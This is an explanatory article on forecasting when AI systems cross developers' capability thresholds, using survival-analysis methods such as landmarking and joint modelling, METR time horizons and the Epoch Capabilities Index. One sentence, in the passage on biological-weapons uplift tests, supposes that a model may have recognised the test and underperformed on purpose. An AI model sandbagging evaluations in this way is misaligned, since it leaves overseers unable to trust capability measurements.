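# Forecasting when an AI system crosses a capability threshold: landmarking, joint models and the risk of a wrong growth curve

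## The forecasting problem and the statistics it needs

AI developers and outside evaluators test successive AI systems on similar tasks. Many developers have set thresholds, which are scores or findings at which they will treat a capability as dangerous and add safeguards. Forecasting a crossing means using the results so far to estimate how likely a system is to reach the threshold by some future date.

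Doctors face a similar problem. A man who has had radiotherapy for prostate cancer returns regularly for a blood test, and his doctor wants to estimate his chance of relapse over the next few years from all the readings to date. Statisticians call such an estimate a dynamic prediction. It is the probability that an event happens within a stated period, given the measurements so far, and it is updated with each new measurement. *Landmarking 2.0* (Putter and van Houwelingen, 2021) describes two widely used approaches, landmarking and joint modelling. Both need a record of repeated measurements and a record of who had the event and when. An AI forecaster can assemble the same two records, but an AI threshold is often a value of the measured score itself, whereas a relapse is a separate event from the blood test.

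### A probability for a window

At a date s, called the landmark time, the forecaster estimates the probability that the score will reach the threshold by s + w, using only scores recorded up to s. The prediction window, w, is the length of time the forecast covers. Repeating the calculation for windows of one month, two months, three months and so on gives the distribution of the crossing time.

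A single date leaves out the part of that distribution that a decision needs. Suppose that at month 12, Ana and Ben both give month 24 as their best guess, but Ana gives a 5% chance of a crossing by month 18 and Ben gives 30%. A developer that needs six months to install security measures can wait a little if it believes Ana and should start now if it believes Ben. As a rough rule, if an unprepared crossing would cause a loss ten times the expense of preparing now, and preparation would prevent the whole loss, then preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing before the work could otherwise be finished exceeds one in ten.

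Probabilities are also easier to check afterwards. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a crossing to each of many separate windows, a crossing should occur in about 30% of them. A single predicted date will nearly always be wrong by some amount, and readers can't tell from it how large an error the forecaster expected.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already commit to producing something close to this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and developers must justify them, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. Developers may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, but the measure requiring these estimates does not specify a statistical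 method.

### A worked series

The running example uses the invented series below. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the task length, in hours, that the system can handle, so that length doubles with each one-point increase.

| Month | Score | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 0.495 | 1.4 hours |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2.1 hours |
| 9 | 1.755 | 3.4 hours |
| 12 | 2.52 | 5.7 hours |
| Threshold | 5 | 32 hours |

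At month 12 the system is 2.48 doublings short of the threshold. It gained an average of 0.21 doublings a month over the whole year, and at that pace it would cross around month 24. Over the last three months it gained 0.255 a month, and at that pace it would cross around month 22. Both estimates assume that a past pace will continue, and neither gives a probability.

The score is modeled on the "50% time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated these horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm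 of human time. The invented series starts at one hour, above the flat range, so treating each doubling as an equal step is defensible here.

Real systems have already gone past 32 hours. METR released its latest figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of press coverage of that release, gives a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The invented system's horizon doubled more slowly, about every 4.8 months over its year.

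### Survival, hazard and censoring

The survival probability S(t) is the chance that the crossing time T falls later than t. Survival here means staying below the threshold. If ten developers start below it, two cross in the first twelve months, and four more cross in the next six, then S(12) = 0.8 and S(18) = 0.4. A forecaster at month 12 considers only the eight developers in the risk set, meaning those still under observation that have not yet crossed. Four of those eight cross by month 18, so a developer still below the threshold at month 12 has a one-half chance of crossing in that window, which is 1 − S(18)/S(12).

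The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among units that have not yet had it. In the example, it averages about 0.019 a month during the first year and 0.116 a month during the next six months. Survival is the exponential of minus the total hazard added up over time. Six months at 0.116 add up to about 0.7, and exp(−0.7) is again roughly one half.

When the hazard is rising, the longer a subject goes without the event, the more likely it is to happen soon. Lecture slides by Putter and van Houwelingen (2025), also titled *Landmarking 2.0*, illustrate this with a patient who is still alive but whose outlook worsens over time. Scores that climb towards a fixed threshold should produce the same pattern, so a six-month probability computed at month 0 would no longer apply at month 12.

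The crossing time T is censored when we know only a range that contains it. Suppose one series crosses the threshold at month 10, another crosses at month 14, and a third is still below it at month 18, when its developer stops publishing results. The two known crossing times average 12 months, which is too early an estimate for all three series because it leaves out the slowest. Survival methods keep the third series and record that T > 18. T is also censored if a system tests below the threshold at month 9 and above it at month 12, because we know only that it crossed between those months.

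The standard methods assume that the reason a unit stops being observed is unrelated to how close it was to the event, but this assumption can fail. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* (Tsiatis and Davidian, 2004) gives the example of HIV studies, where sicker patients may die or withdraw earlier and so leave fewer measurements, which biases an ordinary analysis of the trend. A developer that stopped publishing scores because its systems were nearing a threshold would distort an AI data set in the same way.

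### Each series' own line, and noisy readings of it

A mixed model is a regression that gives each series its own level and slope while treating those levels and slopes as draws from a common distribution. In its simplest form, the underlying score of series i at month t is

X_i(t) = (β0 + b0_i) + (β1 + b1_i) t

Here β0 and β1 are the average starting level and average slope, and b0_i and b1_i are series i's deviations from them. The straight line is an assumption about the growth curve, and an analyst can replace it with another shape.

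The common distribution helps most when a series is short. Suppose slopes across developers average 0.20 points a month with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a new developer's few scores suggest a slope of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05. Both sources are equally precise, so the model's estimate is halfway between them, at 0.25. Once more scores have cut the standard error to 0.025, the estimate moves to 0.28. Rizopoulos, Murawska and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis*, describe the same borrowing of information using two patients whose readings match for three years. If only one of them has readings up to year five, the model uses her later readings to fill in the other's.

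Then there is measurement error. What the analyst sees is the underlying score plus noise:

observed score = X_i(t) + error

Medical measurements vary because bodies fluctuate from day to day and tests are imperfect. In AI scores, much of the noise comes from the choice of tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR note, reports that only about 230 tasks cover task lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, or one point up or down on the scale of the worked series.

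The uncertainty can be much greater at the top of the range. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In the worked example, an interval that wide would include both the latest score of 5.7 hours and the 32-hour threshold.

An error that shifts every score by the same amount can leave the trend unchanged but still affect a threshold forecast, which also depends on the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is equivalent to 1.2 points, or around five months of progress at the worked series' recent pace.

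### The target

With these pieces the quantity to estimate is

π(s, w) = Pr(T ≤ s + w | T > s, scores up to s)

Here π is the probability that the crossing happens by s + w, given that it has not happened by s and given the scores seen so far. Ferrer, Putter and Proust-Lima (2018) define it this way in *Individual dynamic predictions using landmarking and joint modelling*, in a version that allows for several competing kinds of event. Rizopoulos and colleagues and Putter and van Houwelingen use π for the probability of *surviving* the window, so their π is one minus the π used here.

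For the worked series at month 12 with a one-year window, the target is π(12, 12), which is the chance of reaching 32 hours by month 24, given five scores, the last of which is 2.52. When a sixth score arrives at month 15, the forecaster can keep the end date and compute π(15, 9), or keep the window length and compute π(15, 12). A medical tutorial, *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Markers and Time-to-Event Outcomes*, plots such updates for two patients who had heart surgery, with a new probability curve after each measurement of the aortic root.

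The obvious tool for the job does not work unaided. The Cox model, the standard regression for hazards, can tie the hazard at each moment to the score at that moment:

hazard(t) = h0(t) × exp(β X(t))

With β = 0.7, for example, each extra doubling of task length roughly doubles the hazard. Putter and van Houwelingen call this model helpful for understanding biology but "useless in predicting the future", because a forecast for the window after s would need the scores after s. Landmarking avoids this problem by relating the event only to the scores observed by s. Joint modelling instead predicts the path of the score and feeds the prediction into the hazard.

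### Where the two methods came from

Landmarking was developed to correct a mistake in cancer research. Investigators used to compare the survival of patients whose tumours responded to chemotherapy with that of patients whose tumours did not, counting from the start of treatment. Patients who died before they had time to respond were counted as non-responders, which made response look better for survival than it was. Anderson, Cain and Gelber pointed this out in 1983 and proposed choosing a fixed time after the start of treatment, keeping only the patients still alive and under observation at that time, grouping them by their response so far, and measuring survival from then on.

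The correction can be large. *Challenges of Guarantee-Time Bias* (Giobbie-Hurder, Gelber and Regan, 2013) uses data from a breast-cancer trial in which some women's periods stopped during follow-up. Among women whose tumours lacked oestrogen receptors, a naive comparison gave those whose periods had stopped a 44% lower hazard of relapse and similar events. An analysis restricted to women still disease-free at 18 months gave a 38% higher hazard, with a confidence interval from 25% lower to 157% higher, so the apparent benefit disappeared.

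Van Houwelingen (2007), in *Dynamic Prediction by Landmarking in Event History Analysis*, turned landmarking into a forecasting method by fitting models directly to the individuals still at risk at each landmark. With AI scores, the forecaster takes the series still at risk at landmark s, summarises each one's scores up to that date, and fits a survival model to the crossings in the window that follows. The forecaster then enters the same summary of a new series into the fitted model to get its probability of crossing in that window.

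Joint models grew out of AIDS trials. In the 1990s, as Tsiatis and Davidian recount, researchers argued over whether the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, could stand in for progression to AIDS or death when judging a treatment. If it could, trials would not have had to wait as long for results. But clinics measured the counts only at visits, the counts were noisy, and the usual fix of carrying the last reading forward gave biased results, as Prentice had shown in 1982. At first, statisticians smoothed each patient's counts and then used the smoothed values in a hazard model, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. Faucett and Thomas in 1996 and Wulfsohn and Tsiatis in 1997 were among those who modelled the counts and the event times together.

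A joint model of AI scores combines a mixed model for the scores with a hazard model for the crossing times. The analyst fits both at once, linking them through each series' underlying trajectory. To forecast a new series, the analyst estimates its trajectory from its scores and the fact that it has not yet crossed, extends the trajectory through the forecast window, and converts the hazard over that window into a probability of crossing in it.

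## Defining the crossing and assembling the scores

Both methods start from a table of scores and a list of crossing dates. A cancer clinic gets these almost ready-made, because doctors agree on what a patient is and largely on what a relapse is. An AI forecaster has to decide what counts as a crossing, whose scores to follow and which scale to use, then assemble the record from tests that keep changing.

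### What counts as a crossing

The easiest event to work with is a score passing a number, as in the worked series. For example, an online post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. Anyone with the scores could then tell whether and roughly when the crossing had happened.

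The largest developers have written few thresholds like that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected the wording that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. The table below paraphrases the three companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's entry comes from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 text of the safety framework that Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced, and Anthropic's from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026).

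| Developer | Threshold | What a forecaster needs in order to date it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A measure of "a generation" and of the 2024 pace |
| Google DeepMind | Developers have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | The historical rate and a meaning for "substantially" |
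| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A judgement about replacement, or a baseline pace and evidence about the cause |

None of the three contains a benchmark score, and neither do the companies' thresholds for other dangers. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, and says in its current policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

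Some of the tests that inform these judgements produce numbers. Anthropic tested how much its models help people with biological-weapons protocols, with a twofold improvement set in advance as a warning level. Anterola and colleagues report a ratio of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, released that November. A straight line through those points would have put the next model, Opus 4.6, just above 2 in February 2026, but Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and underperformed.

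A forecaster could also define the crossing as a developer's announcement. This is closer to a medical relapse, because it is separate from the score and depends on somebody's judgment. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached", so the forecaster has to decide beforehand which one counts as a crossing.

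It can be hard to say when a system crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows it through a series of the company's stock-market filings. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

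Outside evaluators had looked at earlier dates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's later evidence as showing that the crossing had happened by early November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment.

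So the crossing time for one threshold at one company could be anywhere from mid-July to November 10, or still in the future if only a released model can count as crossing. The November announcement rests on Anthropic's expectations, so anyone trying to predict it would have had to predict Anthropic's own forecast.

The definition also changed during the year. In April 2026, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. By July, it also compared the pace with the fastest extended progress, over at least three model generations, that it had seen without such help. This makes the test harder to meet. A forecaster making a prediction in May to be scored in November would have to specify which version applied.

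### Measuring a change of pace

Because these thresholds for AI research mostly concern speed, Anterola and colleagues propose a common rule that outsiders could check. A developer crosses the threshold when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The factor of five comes from OpenAI. Three months at that pace would produce fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress, twelve more than usual. A year at Anthropic's doubled pace would produce the same gain.

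To apply the rule, an analyst takes a developer's newest leading model and an earlier one, and divides the gain in score by the time between them:

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

C is a capability score and t is a release date. The analyst then divides r by r0, the developer's rate of progress in a fixed past period. The period must stay fixed because steady acceleration would otherwise keep raising the baseline, and the ratio might never reach five. If a developer releases models less than three months apart, the analyst goes back to the most recent leading model that is at least three months older.

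The paper's test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic published that assessment on April 7, 2026. Opus 4.6, which scored 152, came out only 61 days before Mythos, so the calculation instead uses Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos. The baseline runs from Claude 3 Opus, at 122, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 138.

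Mythos: (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

Baseline: (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

Ratio: 43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66

Both gains are 16 points, so the ratio is 357 days divided by 134 days, or about 2.66, which is well short of five. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead gives 3.29, but that interval is too short for the rule.

The scores are approximate because the researchers extracted them from a PDF. If all four were wrong by one point, the ratio could be as low as 2.1 or as high as 3.4. Mythos would still fall short of the required multiple of five, though it would pass if the requirement were two. Passing would not be enough to meet Anthropic's own threshold, which also requires a plausible link to automation and a comparison with the company's fastest earlier progress.

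The cause is hard to identify because a developer that doubled its computing power could produce the same jump in scores. The researchers suggest checking whether benchmarks of AI research are also improving unusually fast, and whether spending on computation has changed. Much of the best evidence is private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3.

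The rule also registers a model's effect on research only in its successors, because the model's own gain came from work done before it could help anyone. Since the calculation uses release dates, a developer could lower its measured pace by delaying a model's release.

Forecasting a change of pace is a different problem from forecasting a level. The worked series gained 0.495 points in its first three months and 0.765 in its last three, or 1.55 times as much. The system is about halfway to its threshold of 5 points, but its growth is far from a fivefold acceleration. Rates are also noisier than scores. If each index score had an independent standard error of one point, the Mythos rate of 43.6 points a year would have a standard error of nearly four, because the calculation combines the errors of two scores and scales a 134-day difference up to a full year.

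### Whose scores to follow

Landmarking and joint modelling both rely on comparisons between units. A clinic with 300 patients, 90 of whom relapsed, can estimate how often a reading of a given size came before a relapse and how much patients' slopes vary. A forecaster with three series and one crossing can't estimate either with any confidence.

If the units are developers, the sample is small. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey of twelve published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. Splitting each developer into model families adds rows but little information, because a company's model families share staff, data and methods.

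Benchmarks are more plentiful. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assembled 38 of them and note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that leading models reach the top of the scale. A forecaster could treat each benchmark as a patient and a score of, say, 90% as the event, which would supply dozens of crossings. But the same few models produce all of these crossings, and progress on a school-level science quiz may reveal little about future progress on a test of cyberattacks.

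The remaining choice is a single record series of the best score any system has achieved so far. A government is likely to ask when the first system anywhere will cross the threshold, and this series fits that question. However, it can contain only one crossing, after which there is nothing left to forecast. A mixed model also has no other series to borrow information from, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed growth curve.

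A record series also runs slightly high, because the top score partly reflects luck. Suppose five systems are equally capable and each test result has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the five results will on average be about 0.6 points too high, which is more than two months of progress at the worked series' recent pace.

Even ten developers would provide fewer than ten independent cases, because some shocks affect several developers at once. One example is the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the estimates by Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's score rose from 1.77 with GPT-4o to 2.28 with o1, its first full reasoning model. Anthropic's rose from 1.97 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.22 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet using extended thinking, released within a few months of o1. The leading models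 were gaining 0.55 units a year on this scale, so OpenAI's increase equalled nearly a year of progress. Other improvements contributed to both increases, but the same new technique raised two supposedly separate series at about the same time.

A standard formula for averages gives a sense of the cost. If n units have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

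independent units. With ten developers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. An analysis that treated them as ten would report far too narrow a range of uncertainty.

Crossings are also likely to bunch together. When Ho and colleagues made their estimates, the ten most capable models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress at 0.55 units a year. If one developer crosses, several others may follow before anyone has had time to learn from the first, and a forecaster can learn little from six crossings in one spring about what would happen after a different kind of breakthrough.

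For declared events, a hazard model can't easily separate the effect of a higher score from the effect of a later date. Scores rise over time at every developer, and developers may also become more cautious as new laws arrive and rivals make announcements. Medical studies can separate the two effects more easily because patients start treatment in different years, whereas AI developers are all observed over the same period.

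### Choosing a scale

METR's time horizon needs a fuller definition here, because its construction affects the shape of the growth curve. METR had software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of tasks it used an expert's figure instead. It then ran each AI model on the tasks and fitted a curve for that model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human t hours:

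log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log2(t)

At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so the base-2 logarithm of the horizon is a/b. With a = 2 and b = 0.8, the logarithm is 2.5 and the horizon is 5.7 hours, about the same as in the worked series at month 12. Such a system would succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks.

This formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the systems in their October 2026 reanalysis, which found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all twelve measures tried. It shows difficulty rising much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The change mattered most for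 systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those systems' estimates moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

In an invented example, an AI's ability grows by one unit every six months, and each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except in the flat region, where it adds only a fifth of a unit. The system needs a year to get from half a minute to 2 minutes. It then crosses the flat region, from 2 minutes to 30, in less than five months, and needs another year to get from 30 minutes to 2 hours. On the time-horizon scale, progress appears to speed up fivefold and then slow down again, although ability has grown at a constant rate throughout. A forecaster who extrapolated from the middle period would expect every later threshold far too soon.

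Rescaling the score and the threshold together doesn't change when the crossing happens, but it can change the forecast a lot. In the worked series, extending the last three months' pace on the logarithmic scale puts the crossing around month 22. On the scale of plain hours, the system gained 2.4 hours over the same three months. At that pace, it would go from 5.7 hours to the 32-hour threshold around month 45.

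Measured horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which is some reason to prefer logarithms, but only within the range of tasks that METR has tested. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the relation between human time and difficulty need not stay the same for longer tasks, and the curve could become flat or steep again.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does without human times. It applies the method of Ho and colleagues, which places AI models and benchmarks on one scale by fitting

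score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scale can cover many years because difficult new benchmarks can replace saturated ones.

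The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. The researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero, but the published index is scaled differently. Anthropic's version also uses a different set of benchmarks, so its score of 161 for Mythos can't be compared directly with the public index. Anyone who sets a threshold on such an index has to specify the version.

The two measures agree fairly well. Among the models that had both, a straight-line fit from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. So a trend that looks straight on one measure should look roughly straight on the other, at least over the range they share.

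A general index can still be a poor measure of a specific danger. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on a benchmark involving images. A model from a developer that concentrates on code could therefore cross a cyberattack threshold early, even if its overall score looked ordinary.

### Building the record

Release dates only give a range for when a crossing happened. If the threshold on Anthropic's index had been 155, Opus 4.6 would have been below it in February 2026 and Mythos above it on April 7, so the simplest approach is to record a crossing somewhere in those 61 days. Developers have working models before they publish them, however, so the capability may have existed inside the company well before the announcement. Anterola and colleagues would ideally use the date a model became available internally, but companies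 don't always disclose it. A forecaster should decide whether the event is a developer having the capability or the public getting access to it, and date every series by the same rule.

Scores also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers choose the instructions, the software tools and the amount of computation a model may use. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If testers add such a technique halfway through a series, the score jumps even if the models have not improved. The best fix is to rerun some older models under the new conditions and measure the difference. Otherwise, the record should at least mark where the method changed, so the statistical model can allow for a step.

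Scores near the top of a test are distorted in a different way. On the S-shaped curve above, with α set to 1, a one-unit gain in capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% to only about 98%. Mistakes in the questions can also keep even a perfect system below 100%. Progress then seems to level off, and a forecaster who mistakes the plateau in scores for a plateau in capability will predict a late crossing or none.

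By May 2026, Anterola and colleagues judged METR's time horizon close to this point, because its test contained only a few tasks that leading models could not complete. The longest tasks in the set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed take people around 30 hours. The 32-hour threshold in the worked series would be just beyond them, so a crossing could be estimated only by extrapolation. When a model solves nearly everything, its score should be recorded as above some value, much as a crossing in survival analysis is recorded as happening after the last observation.

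Evaluators replace tests that have become too easy, so a series may combine scores from different versions of a test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope linking new scores to old was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every score by the same factor. With the estimated slope, systems one doubling apart on the old version are about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. A series that doubled every 4.8 months on the old version would therefore double about every 4.0 months on the new one, with no change in the systems.

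With seven systems, the size of that correction is uncertain. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would require testing about 31 systems on both versions.

The answer can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 when he converted percentages to log-odds, the log(p / (1 − p)) used above, and 1.312 when he used plain percentages. In log-odds, the new exam looks like the old one with a constant amount of difficulty added, but in percentages it appears to stretch the differences between systems.

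Combined measures can let later information into a forecast. The Epoch method estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so results from 2026 can alter the score of a model released in 2024. A landmark forecast may use only what was known at the landmark time. A backtest set in 2024 that uses today's index values breaks this rule and will probably make the forecasting method look more accurate than it is. The forecaster can avoid this by using an archived copy of the index or by refitting it with only the results available in 2024.

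The rest of Costa's audit examines where the numbers come from. His record runs to August 12, 2026, and covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. It is a selected sample, so its percentages don't describe all AI testing. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 main quantitative results (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, the record had the equivalent of fewer than two equally represented sources. Those 52 results are based on the same tasks, so they can share the same errors, and a model that assumes independent errors will be overconfident about the trend.

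The missing data also follow a pattern. METR horizons existed for 26 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers had not released the weights for download, but for none of the 35 open-weight systems. An open-weight developer could therefore cross a time-horizon threshold without any score in this record showing it. Estimates of training computation, which could help to explain or predict the scores, were missing for 19 of the closed systems, and only seven systems had both a horizon and a computation estimate.

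## How to forecast with landmarking

Landmarking fits an ordinary regression to past cases. The regression gives a new series a probability of crossing the threshold close to the rate at which similar past series crossed it.

### The steps

1. Fix the landmark time s and the window w. For the worked series, s is month 12 and w is 12 months.
2. Keep only the series in the risk set at s.
3. Reduce each series' scores up to s to one or two numbers, such as its distance from the threshold and its slope.
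4. Stop the clock at s + w. A series that crosses later counts as one that did not cross in the window.
5. Fit a regression that relates crossing to the summaries. A Cox model uses the dates of the crossings, and a binary regression uses only whether each series crossed.
6. Compute the same summaries for the series of interest and enter them into the fitted model.
7. When new scores arrive, move to a later landmark and repeat.

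The table shows what three invented developers contribute at two landmarks, with a 12-month window.

| Developer | Full history | Row at month 6 (window ends at month 18) | Row at month 12 (window ends at month 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crosses at month 16 | Crosses after 10 months | Crosses after 4 months |
| B | Crosses at month 10 | Crosses after 4 months | No row |
| C | Below the threshold at month 21, then stops publishing | No crossing in 12 months | No crossing in 9 months, then unknown |

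B has no row at month 12 because it has already crossed the threshold, and the forecast is only for series that have not. A score published for A at month 14 would not appear in either of A's rows.

Dropping B loses a lot of information when crossings are rare. *Delayed kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* lists as a drawback of landmarking that each landmark needs a new model, which discards the units that have already had the event.

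### From hazard to probability

The landmark Cox model is

hazard(t | s) = h0(t | s) × exp(β Z(s)), for s < t ≤ s + w

Z(s) is the summary of the scores up to s, and h0 is the baseline hazard, the hazard when Z(s) is zero. With two summaries, βZ(s) becomes β1 × gap + β2 × slope. The summary keeps its landmark value throughout the window, so the forecast doesn't require future scores.

Software estimates β by looking at each crossing in turn and comparing the series that crossed with the others still at risk on that date. This leaves the baseline hazard unknown, and the forecast needs it. The usual solution is the Breslow estimator, which Rizopoulos and colleagues use for landmark forecasts. It adds up one term for each crossing in the window:

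H0 = sum over crossings of 1 / (total of exp(β Z(s)) for the series still at risk on that date)

The probability of crossing for a new series with summary Z\*(s) is then

π(s, w) = 1 − exp(−H0 × exp(β Z\*(s)))

Suppose four series are at risk at month 12, with relative hazards exp(βZ) of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The series with relative hazard 4 crosses at month 15, when the four relative hazards sum to 8, so it adds 1/8 to H0. The series with relative hazard 2 crosses at month 20, when the remaining three sum to 4, so it adds 1/4. No others cross by month 24, so H0 is 0.375. The probability that a new series crosses by month 24 is 1 − exp(−0.75), or 53%, if its relative hazard is 2, and 31% if it is 1. The example takes β as given because four series would be far too few to estimate it.

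The forecast also needs a margin of error. Ferrer and colleagues found that nobody had proposed one for landmark forecasts, so they devised a method based on repeated simulation. The analyst draws a new set of coefficients at random, reflecting the uncertainty of the estimates, and recomputes the summaries. The analyst then gives each series in the risk set a random weight averaging one, rebuilds the baseline hazard with those weights and records the resulting forecast. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded forecasts give the margin of error.

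Other regressions can replace the Cox model. *Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome* averages many decision trees, a method that handles complicated relationships well. The method predicted less well than the Cox model when there were few variables and simple relationships, and a data set of AI scores will usually have few variables.

### Summarising a history

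The simplest summary is the last score, which the analyst carries forward to the landmark. This ignores measurement error and all earlier scores, and it treats even a five-month-old score as current. As a partial remedy, Putter and van Houwelingen describe adding the age of the last score as another variable, so that the regression can estimate how much to discount old scores.

Adding a slope distinguishes two series that have the same latest score but are changing at different rates. Rizopoulos and colleagues calculate the slope from the last two measurements. This slope responds quickly to a recent change of pace, but any error in either score directly affects it.

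In the two-stage version, the analyst first fits a mixed model to the scores, then uses each series' estimated level and slope at s as the summaries in the survival model. Because the mixed model draws on every score and on the other series, one odd result has less influence. *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* (Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli, 2026) adapts this approach to diseases in which some patients will never relapse. In the paper's simulations, it gave better predictions than carrying the last value forward.

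They fit the mixed model only to measurements taken up to the landmark, in patients still at risk. A mixed model fitted to the whole record would use developer A's scores from months 14 and 16 to estimate A's slope at month 12. The regression would then be fitted to unusually accurate slopes, but the forecaster would have to apply it to a new series whose slope is much less certain.

The second stage still treats the estimated level and slope as exact, which Putter and van Houwelingen warn could be too optimistic. For example, it treats a slope estimated from three scores as just as precise as one estimated from thirty.

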